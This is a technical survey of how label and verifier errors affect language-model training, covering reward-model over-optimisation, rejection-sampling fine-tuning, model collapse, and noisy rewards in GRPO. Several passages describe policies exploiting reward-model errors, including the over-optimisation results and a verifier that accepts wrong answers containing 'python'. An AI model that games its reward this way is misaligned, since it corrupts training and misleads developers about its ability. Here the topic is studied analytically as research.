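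The developer has to choose ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real data, but agreement of 63% would imply an error rate of about 25% if all disagreement came from mistakes. No single value is right for every pair, because annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than others. *CleanRM* (2026) therefore allows each pair its own error rate and uses a few carefully checked judgements to help the reward model learn from the rest. Other methods change how much each pair counts, as in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), or model the uncertainty in each preference, as in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

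Correcting for random flips strengthens a shared preference for long answers rather than removing it, because the correction treats some choices of the short answer as mistakes. In the example where 65% prefer the longer of two equally good answers, setting ε to 0.2 raises the learned gap from 0.62 to 1.10.

### How selection finds a reward model's errors

A reward model that is right on most pairs can still be poor at picking the best answer. Suppose a language model writes many answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus some error, so the top-scoring answer tends to have high quality, a large positive error, or both. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are error.

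Gao and colleagues measured what happens as selection gets stronger. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90% of which were available to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then used a proxy to select answers, either by picking the best of n or by reinforcement learning, and scored them with the gold model.

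As selection strengthened, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. They measured the strength of selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold scores followed these curves:

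best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With the best of 60,000, the score would be 7% below the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

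Independent errors like those in the 4-point example would slow the rise in quality but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training data. If the longer answer was better in every training pair, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

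Every label in this experiment was correct, because the gold model defined the right choice. The proxies went wrong because they were small or had too few examples. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out a second problem, which is that real people's labels can differ from what they want.

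Training without a reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Smaller models relied more on length, and correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline in quality.

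Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 improves the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. In their theory, the strength of selection, measured by KL divergence, should grow only as fast as ln M. Selecting harder than that risks favoring the reward model's errors.

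The pattern still held, slightly less neatly, when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, so that 33.6% of them differed from the gold model's choice. The noise was random and mostly affected pairs with similar gold scores, where a wrong choice matters least, so this result doesn't mean that a third of human judgements can be wrong without much harm. A preference that most annotators share would also affect pairs with very different gold scores.

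### Keeping the disagreement

Many of these remedies treat a disputed judgement as a mistake, which can remove the views of a minority. Suppose 70% of people prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones, so that the detailed answer wins 700 of 1,000 pairs and the short one wins 300. A committee of reward models biased towards detail might contradict 5% of the first group and 80% of the second. Dropping the disputed pairs leaves 665 wins for detailed answers and 60 for short ones. The learned reward gap in favour of detail grows from 0.85 to 2.41, as if 92% of people preferred it.

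Language models used as judges can favor one kind of answer where human annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs where annotators disagreed and one answer complied with a request while the other refused. In 68% of cases a language model preferred the answer that complied, and in 18% it preferred the refusal. It also picked a winner about as often when MultiPref's annotators disagreed (73.8%) as when they agreed (73.1%). Hiring experts doesn't avoid disagreement either. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats experts' disagreements as something to study, not only as errors to clean up.

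Keeping every annotator's choice helps, but an ordinary reward model can't make full use of those choices because it gives each answer a single score. An answer that everyone finds acceptable can get the same score as one that half of people love and half hate. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict an average score and a spread for each answer. On MultiPref, these models predicted annotators' choices as well as an ordinary reward model did (66.4% against 66.3%) and were better at spotting divisive pairs. Given one divisive pair and one on which people agreed, the new models would identify the divisive one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

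That is too inaccurate to decide automatically which judgements to keep, but it could help a developer choose which pairs to show to more people. If the new annotators disagree about how long an answer should be, the developer can train the model to ask what the user wants. If they disagree about a fact, someone can look it up.

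## Rejecting model-generated answers before training on them

Some questions have answers that a program can check, such as a sum, or a piece of code that comes with tests. For these, a developer doesn't need people to write solutions or compare answers. The model can write its own training examples, and the developer keeps the ones that pass. This method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, has five steps:

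1. The model writes several answers to each problem, including its working.
2. A checker compares each answer with a key, runs it against tests or scores it with another model, and the developer discards the failures.
3. The developer removes near-duplicates, because a model often solves an easy problem the same way many times.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the remaining answers.
5. The improved model answers the problems again, and the process repeats.

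The model learns nothing from the discarded answers, although V-STaR, a variant that *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes, uses them too.

### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an early version of the method in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few questions with the reasoning written out as a format to imitate. The model then wrote reasoning and one answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was right, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and used the resulting model to answer the questions again.

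This loop stalls when the model can't solve any new problems, because only problems it has solved enter the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed problem as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They removed the hint before training. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

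| Method | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Training questions used | GSM8K accuracy | Training questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | almost none | 3.1% | almost none |
| Fine-tuning on the answers alone | 60.0% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 69.7% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 86.7% | 10.7% | 28.7% |

The best result on CommonsenseQA was almost as high as the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger. Other researchers had fine-tuned that larger model on the answers alone.

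The Chinese company DeepSeek used the method on a much larger scale, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. A version of its model that had already been through one stage of reinforcement learning wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Fixed rules checked some of the answers, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared others with a reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded answers whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, mostly mathematics and code, and the company added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.

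The version trained on this data scored 78.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 74.0% for the previous version. Its score on Aider-Polyglot, a programming test, rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, but its score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. These changes don't measure the effect of rejection, because the mix of tasks changed at the same time. DeepSeek credits the programming gain to added material on software engineering. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained in much the same way.

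### Why filters fail first on hard problems

Suppose only 2% of a model's answers to some hard problems are right, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, it keeps 18 of the 20 right ones and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so the purity of the accepted answers is only 18/116, or about 16%. On easy problems, where 80% of the answers are right, the same checker reaches a purity of 97%. To reach 90% purity on the hard problems, the checker could accept only about 0.2% of wrong answers.

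Checkers can also be less accurate on hard problems. The verifier that Gupta and Joshi describe rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems. If our checker did the same, purity would fall from 16% to 9%.

Filtering also shifts the data towards easy problems. If the model writes 1,000 answers to easy problems and 1,000 to hard ones, the hard problems account for only 14% of the accepted answers and 2% of the accepted answers that are right. A perfect checker would cause the same shift, since it would keep 800 answers to easy problems and 20 to hard ones.

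With a perfect checker, the developer can correct this by sampling more answers. The chance of getting at least one right answer to a hard problem rises from 28% with 16 attempts to 87% with 100. With the imperfect checker, extra attempts also add wrong answers, and the purity of the accepted answers to hard problems stays at 16%. If the developer keeps the same number of accepted answers for easy and hard problems, the purity of the whole set drops from 86% to 56%.

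STaR shows this bias toward easy problems: without hints, its loop used only a quarter of GSM8K's training problems. The bias isn't always a serious problem, because learning to solve easy problems can help a model solve harder ones. When Zelikman and colleagues taught GPT-J to add without hints, it generally did badly on numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. With hints, it could learn several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

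### Right answers by wrong reasoning

STaR checked only the final answer, so it also kept bad reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer. In some accepted CommonsenseQA answers, the model asserted that its choice had the property the question asked for, without explaining why. Hints may make this worse, since a model given the correct answer can write a justification that doesn't support it.

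How often this happens depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40% of questions, always reaching the right answer, and guesses on the other 60%. With five choices, a fifth of the guesses are right, so 12% of all questions pass by luck, and 23% of the accepted reasoning (12/52) is bad. With yes-or-no questions, the figure is 43%. As a check on reasoning, even an error-free answer key therefore has a false acceptance rate of 20% with five choices and 50% with two. For long sums the rate is close to zero, because faulty working rarely produces the right total.

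Sampling more widely can add to the problem. As an alternative to hints, Zelikman and colleagues tried making GPT-J's choice of words more random. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the models trained on them performed worse. In the addition task, the working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

Even so, checking only the answers can improve reasoning. Twenty crowdworkers ranked GPT-J's explanations for questions it had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to prefer the explanation from the trained model.

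A step-level checker examines each line of the working, so it can reject a solution that reached the right answer by luck. But every extra step is another chance to reject a sound solution. Suppose the solutions that pass the answer check have 20 steps each, 77% of them are sound, and the rest have one bad step. If the step checker accepts 98% of good steps and 30% of bad ones, independently, it accepts 67% of the sound solutions and 20% of the unsound ones. This raises purity from 77% to 92% but discards a third of the sound solutions. The checker also favours short solutions, which adds to the tilt towards easy problems.

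Step-level checking also takes more computation. DeepSeek's 395,285 mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens, so a judge would read 2.4 billion tokens in one pass. If it reread the solution so far at each of 20 steps, it would read about ten times as many.

DeepSeek chose not to use reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or whole answers. It had found that a policy learns to exploit reward models in long reinforcement-learning runs, which is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more computing power. Exploitation is less of a concern in a single round of filtering, because the model has less opportunity to learn the reward model's mistakes.

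### Model collapse

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on model output that someone has checked, but a model can also learn from unchecked model output on the web. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data when it pretrained its base model, though it noticed that some of the web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Model collapse is the loss of quality that can occur when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones. The best-known study is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). In its basic design, each model trained on a fixed number of samples from the previous model's output. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that rare events disappeared and the models' behaviour narrowed markedly.

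Chance alone can remove rare cases from such a chain. Suppose white tigers appear in one document in 10,000, and each model writes 10,000 documents to train the next. Even if the first model reproduces the frequency exactly, there is a 37% chance that none of its documents mentions a white tiger. If that happens, the second model has no examples of white tigers to learn from, and neither does any model after it.

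That can happen only if the original documents are gone. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that data on the web accumulates instead. To compare the two cases, they trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the new stories replaced the old ones. In the other, the researchers added them to everything collected so far.

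When new stories replaced old ones, each generation of models predicted real TinyStories text less well than the one before. When the stories accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. Accumulating also made the training sets larger, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with a set of new ones as large as the accumulated set. The models still got worse, but more slowly. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests whether keeping the original data helps, not whether people have to have written it.

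Results with images were less reassuring. In models that generated faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a different kind of model deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated.

They explain the difference with linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates new noisy labels from its own fit. Let c be the error of the first model, which has only real data. After n generations,

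error if data is replaced = c × n

error if data accumulates = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

With replacement, every generation adds its own noise to all the noise it inherited. With accumulation, generation i's labels make up only 1/i of the dataset, so their noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much, and the squared error by 1/i². That sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each generation trains only on new synthetic data, but on i times as much of it, the terms are roughly 1/i, and their sum keeps growing slowly. In multiples of c, the errors are:

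| Generation | Replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the real data therefore limits the damage in this model, but adding synthetic data never improves the fit beyond what the real data alone achieved. *Context Collapse* describes a more pessimistic result, a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The two results can both be true, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit over the generations, while the proof concerns whether more data still helps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also cites work showing that the share of real data has to stay high enough for training to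 remain stable.

### Verified selection

Neither of these designs checks the synthetic data. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained new models only on synthetic answers, but selected the answers first. They say a new model has collapsed if it is worse than the generator, the model that wrote the answers.

The first task was to calculate the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix, which ordinary software can easily compute exactly. A generator trained on 200,000 examples got 20.2% of new matrices right to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, it often failed to rank a right answer highest. At least one candidate was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the top-ranked candidate was right for only 19.2%.

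The researchers then trained new models on up to 10 million matrices, each with one answer from the generator. A model trained on unchecked answers was worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much data as the generator had seen. Keeping only the right answers nearly doubled accuracy. The researchers also tested checkers that accepted every right answer and a random share of the wrong ones. With 10 million answers, a checker that let through about 54% of the wrong ones was enough for the new model to match the generator. That checker raised the share of right answers in the training data only from 20% to about 32%.

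Their theory covers a simpler case with two possible labels and unlimited data. Using A and F for the true and false acceptance rates, the trained model is perfect if the generator's error rate is below

1 / (1 + F/A)

and always wrong if it is above. This is the purity formula in another form, because the error rate is below that limit exactly when more than half of the accepted labels are right. For the checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the limit is an error rate of 90%, so the hard problems, with 98% of answers wrong, are beyond it. When there are many possible answers, as with eigenvalues, wrong answers may scatter, and a model can learn from a less pure set.

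A model that writes better summaries isn't always better at selecting them for training. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then used it to summarise all of them. They kept the summaries that scored best by one of three measures: word overlap with the human summary, the probability Llama 2 itself assigned to the text, or the probability a fine-tuned Llama 3 assigned to it. Selecting by overlap worked best. Training on the top eighth of the synthetic summaries by this measure produced a better model than training on all the human summaries, though the test also measured word overlap. Training on Llama 2's selections also produced a better model than the one that generated the summaries. Llama 3's selections were about as good as random ones, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2.

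The researchers suggest that Llama 2 picked examples that were easy for it to learn, while Llama 3's preferences had little to do with how good Llama 2's summaries were. Llama 2 had also summarised articles that were not in its original training set, so the summaries it selected contained new information from those articles. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can improve indefinitely by choosing among its own answers to the same questions.

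### Repeating the loop

Feng and colleagues tested a single round of selection. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) distinguishes near-term improvement from long-term behaviour, and *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines whether verification can make a model's own output useful without more real answers.

A simplified calculation shows why the number of rounds matters. Take the hard problems again, with 2% of answers right, and suppose each new model gives every kind of answer as often as it appeared among the accepted ones. If the checker's mistakes are random, the ratio of right to wrong answers rises ninefold each round. Now suppose instead that 1% of the original answers share a flaw that the checker never catches, and that it accepts 9% of the other wrong answers. Its overall false acceptance rate is still about 10%, but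 the outcome is very different:

| Rounds | Right answers, random mistakes | Right answers, one flaw always accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 62% | 48% |
| 3 | 94% | 58% |
| 4 | 99% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 41% |

The checker accepts all the flawed answers but only 90% of the right ones, so the ratio of flawed to right answers rises in every round. The share of answers that pass the check also rises, from 12% at the start to 96% after ten rounds. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think the model was steadily improving. People who checked a small sample of accepted answers after each round would find the problem, if they could recognise the flaw.

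### How much filtering helps

Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of filtering with CuratorKIT, their open-source program for generating and checking training data. They used three Qwen3 models of different sizes to generate questions and answers about 1,500 passages from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. They then used a larger model to check whether each answer followed from its passage and, separately, whether it was a good answer. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each set and scored it on 1,400 test examples with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

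| Size of generator (parameters) | Unfiltered | Both checks | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.523 | 0.539 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.5% |
| 8 billion | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.5% |

The benefit of filtering shrank as the generator improved. Switching from the smallest generator to the largest without filtering raised the score by 9.7%, about three times the gain from filtering the smallest generator's output. One possible reason follows from the purity formula. A checker that accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones raises purity from 60% to 93%, but it adds only about 4 points when 95% of the answers are already good.

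The two smaller gains could be noise, since the paper gives no range for repeated runs. The researchers also deliberately added errors to a fifth of the examples, which probably made filtering look more useful than it would be on ordinary model output.

The two checks mostly caught different examples. With the smallest generator, 7% of examples failed only the check against the passage, 32% failed only the quality check and 18% failed both. Discarding all of these would lose more than half of the data, so CuratorKIT tries to identify why each example failed and has the generator rewrite it accordingly. This recovered 32.5% of the rejected examples, compared with 24.9% for simply trying again. It also caught more of the deliberate errors, 67.0% against 53.5%, but still missed a third.

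Each diagnosis can take up to five more model calls. The companion paper, *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), concludes that the size of the generator matters most and that filtering and recovery are secondary. A developer who can afford a better generator should therefore probably pay for one before building a more elaborate filter.

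## Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards answers that fail its check. Reinforcement learning trains on the failed answers as well, making them less likely, so a checker's mistakes can do more damage.

### Scoring each answer against its group

The usual procedure, which compares each answer's reward of 1 or 0 with the average for its group, is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives each answer an advantage:

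advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The sign of the advantage decides whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and its size decides by how much.

Suppose the right answer to a sum is 12 and the policy writes four answers. The table gives their advantages in four situations:

| Answer | Correct key (12) | Correct key, but the verifier rejects the second 12 | Wrong key (15) | Wrong key (20) |
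|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 12 | +1 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 15 | −1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |

If the verifier wrongly rejects the second 12, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The accepted answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and the other three each have −0.25/0.43, or −0.58. If the key is 15, training favours the one wrong answer that matches it and discourages both right ones. If the key is 20, no answer matches it, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

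### How verifier errors can reverse learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how accurate a verifier has to be for this procedure to improve a policy. The result depends on the difference between its true acceptance rate A and its false acceptance rate F:

J = A − F

Let p be the share of the policy's answers to a problem that are wrong. Right answers earn an average reward of A and wrong ones F, so the overall average is (1 − p)A + pF, which equals A − pJ. Subtract that average and divide by the standard deviation σ:

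average advantage of a right answer = pJ/σ

average advantage of a wrong answer = −(1 − p)J/σ

With A at 90%, F at 10% and 70% of answers wrong, right answers have an average advantage of +1.18 and wrong ones −0.51. The gap between the two is always J/σ, and σ is positive, so the sign of J decides which kind of answer becomes more common. In large groups, p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

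where η sets the size of each training step. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. A filter has the same boundary, since it makes a batch purer only if A exceeds F. The formula also gives no change when p is exactly 1, because a verifier can't reward right answers that the policy never writes.

Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate". As long as J is positive, reward errors slow learning down but don't change where it ends. At a J of 0.5, learning takes roughly twice as many steps. However, many developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, and reward errors then affect the final result as well. The penalty and the rewards balance at a point where the policy still gives some wrong answers, and a lower J leaves more of them.

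J can also change during training, because F depends on which wrong answers the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with an accurate verifier. If one wrong answer in 100 contains such a word at first, F is 1% and J looks excellent. But those answers always earn a reward, so the policy writes more of them and F rises.

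### Testing the boundary with Python programs

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on 10,239 Python programming problems with unit tests. The policy, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, wrote eight programs for each problem. They treated the test results as correct and flipped rewards at random to produce chosen values of A and F. They trained for 1,410 steps without the penalty and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

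| J | A | F | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

Learning stalled and reversed where the theory predicted. The collapse at −0.1 may be exaggerated, because a failing model tends to write longer programs, and the training software gave no reward to any that exceeded the length limit. The experiment can't confirm "rate, not fate", since none of the models with imperfect rewards had caught up when training stopped.

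In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The equation predicts this for early training. When most answers are wrong, false acceptances make the rewards vary more, which raises σ and weakens the push from the same J. Rad and colleagues instead cite their formula for late training, but that formula predicts better results for the verifier with no false rejections, which did worse.

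Other models tolerate wrong rewards less well than the theory suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. J was 0.4, so under the theory the model should only have learned more slowly.

### The dispute over wrong labels

Some experiments suggest that a policy can learn well from very poor rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and sometimes inverted every test result for a group of answers. Doing this 20% of the time lowered the final score by less than 1 percentage point, and 30% by about 2 points, although the losses could be larger within the margin of error. Flipping rewards for individual answers lowered the score more, by about 4 points at a rate of only 10%.

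A 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues seemed to go much further. They trained a model on mathematics problems whose answer keys were all supposedly wrong. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it came within 5 points of the same model trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those keys, which were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written and a program had marked wrong. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one on record, and in other cases the program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang then removed correct keys from the whole set in four steps:

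1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers to each problem.
2. A program compared each supposedly wrong key with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that the program had missed.
4. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-5's verdicts by hand, revised its instructions to prevent the mistakes they found, and repeated the check on new examples.

The final hand check found no mistakes, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3%. In all, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct or possibly correct, and removing them left 12,769 problems.

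A model trained only on these wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two mathematics competitions. Zhu and Kang found that every share of wrong keys they tested did harm, with the average score drop rising steadily from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The correct keys explain only part of Shao and colleagues' result, because the model trained on verified wrong keys still beat the untrained model on first attempts. But it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box, so much of the gain may come from learning the format. The model may also have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes most of Qwen's gains from false rewards to benchmark problems it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026)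 found the same kind of memorisation in two Qwen models but not in LLaMA or OLMo.

Zhu and Kang studied human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. For 600 examples, one researcher proposed corrections and another verified them. They corrected 372, or 62%. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters all scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. The test questions came from a version of BIRD with its own errors corrected, so mistakes in the test shouldn't explain the gap.

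Experiments with wrong answer keys sometimes found only small losses. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. Results mostly stayed close to those with correct keys until more than 30% of the keys were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%, while a Llama model began to deteriorate at 50%.

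### Working out J for each problem

Calculating J separately for each problem resolves much of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time the policy attempted a problem, so a group with inverted rewards on one attempt probably had correct ones on the next. If the rewards are inverted 20% of the time, the average update is still 60% as strong as with perfect rewards, and it is in the right direction on every problem. Rad and colleagues' random flips have a similar effect whenever J is positive.

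A mistake in an answer key is there on every attempt. If the verifier accepts only answers that match the key, it rejects every right answer, so A is 0. F is the share of the policy's wrong answers that match the key. For that problem, then,

J = −(share of wrong answers that match the key)

J is negative if the policy ever writes the keyed answer and zero if it never does.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys, and 30% of the policy's wrong answers to those problems match the keys. Across all 1,000 problems, A is 0.8 and F is 0.06, so J is 0.74. Flipping 13% of all rewards at random gives the same J, but training would then push the policy in the right direction on every problem. With the wrong keys, training works normally on 800 problems and pushes the policy in the wrong direction on the other 200. As more of the policy's wrong answers match the wrong keys, J on those 200 problems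 falls towards −1.

This fits Zhu and Kang's experiment, where the wrong keys were answers that the model already tended to write. During training, its average reward was 149% higher with those keys than with correct ones. Their results with random numbers as keys are harder to explain. The model would seldom match a random number, so J should be close to zero and training should do little. Instead, the model ended up well below its untrained level. One possible reason is that when only one answer in a group of 16 matches by chance, it gets an advantage of 3.9, so a few chance matches could have a large effect.

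### Active and inactive labels

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, make the same distinction between keys the policy can reach and keys it can't. They call a wrong label active if the policy sometimes writes it, which makes J negative, and inactive if the policy never does, which makes J zero. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 800 mathematics problems, using text the model was unlikely to produce as inactive labels and wrong answers it had just written as active ones. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 24.8.

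| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Inactive labels waste training problems, but even when they made up 90% of the labels, the remaining correct labels improved the model. When active labels made up 90%, the model ended up worse than before training.

With half of the labels wrong, the model at first improved about equally on problems with right and wrong labels, but later it fell behind on those with wrong labels. Yang and colleagues explain this by the fact that all problems share the same parameters, so what the model learns from one problem can help with another. J for a single problem therefore gives the direction in which that problem alone pushes the model, and the effect of the other problems can outweigh it.

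In their theory, the correct labels prevail as long as the share of wrong ones stays below a threshold. If half the effect of training on a correctly labelled problem carries over to the others, and both kinds of problem have equally strong effects, the threshold is one third. This could explain why some experiments with fixed wrong answer keys found little harm when 30% of the labels were wrong. The theory also assumes that the policy starts out more likely to write the right answer than the wrong one in the key, which often isn't true of hard problems.

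### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows A and F, they can try to cancel the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapt the loss correction for known flip rates:

corrected reward = (reward − F) / (A − F)

If the verifier accepts 80% of right answers (A) and 10% of wrong ones (F), an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right answers then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

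In GRPO, however, this correction has no effect on its own. The advantage formula subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which undoes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected value in place of the advantage, a method they call backward correction.

Their alternative, forward correction, needs only A. It gives accepted answers a value of 1 − A (+0.2 in this example) and rejected ones −A (−0.8). Right answers then average 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so on average training makes only the wrong answers less likely. Forward correction also avoids the division by J that makes backward correction unstable when J is small.

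Both methods assume that A and F are the same for every problem and answer, but they can still work when A and F vary somewhat. In one test, Cai and colleagues made the verifier reject 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accept 20% of wrong answers. Uncorrected training lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for every format and so, according to the theory, the score should have risen. Training with backward correction raised the score to 31.2%, and training with forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

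Wrong keys are much harder to handle because J is negative on some problems even though it is positive on average. Dividing by the average J strengthens the push on every problem, including those where it points the wrong way. Zhu and Kang tested forward correction with half the keys wrong and gave it the true error rate. It did not consistently outperform ordinary GRPO on the three mathematics tests. On the original BIRD examples, models trained with it were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on corrected data.

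### Appeals to a second checker

Rule-based verifiers reject many correct answers for their format, so developers can send rejected answers to a second checker. Cai and colleagues tested this with a small language model as the second checker. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Rules alone | Language-model judge alone | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
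|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
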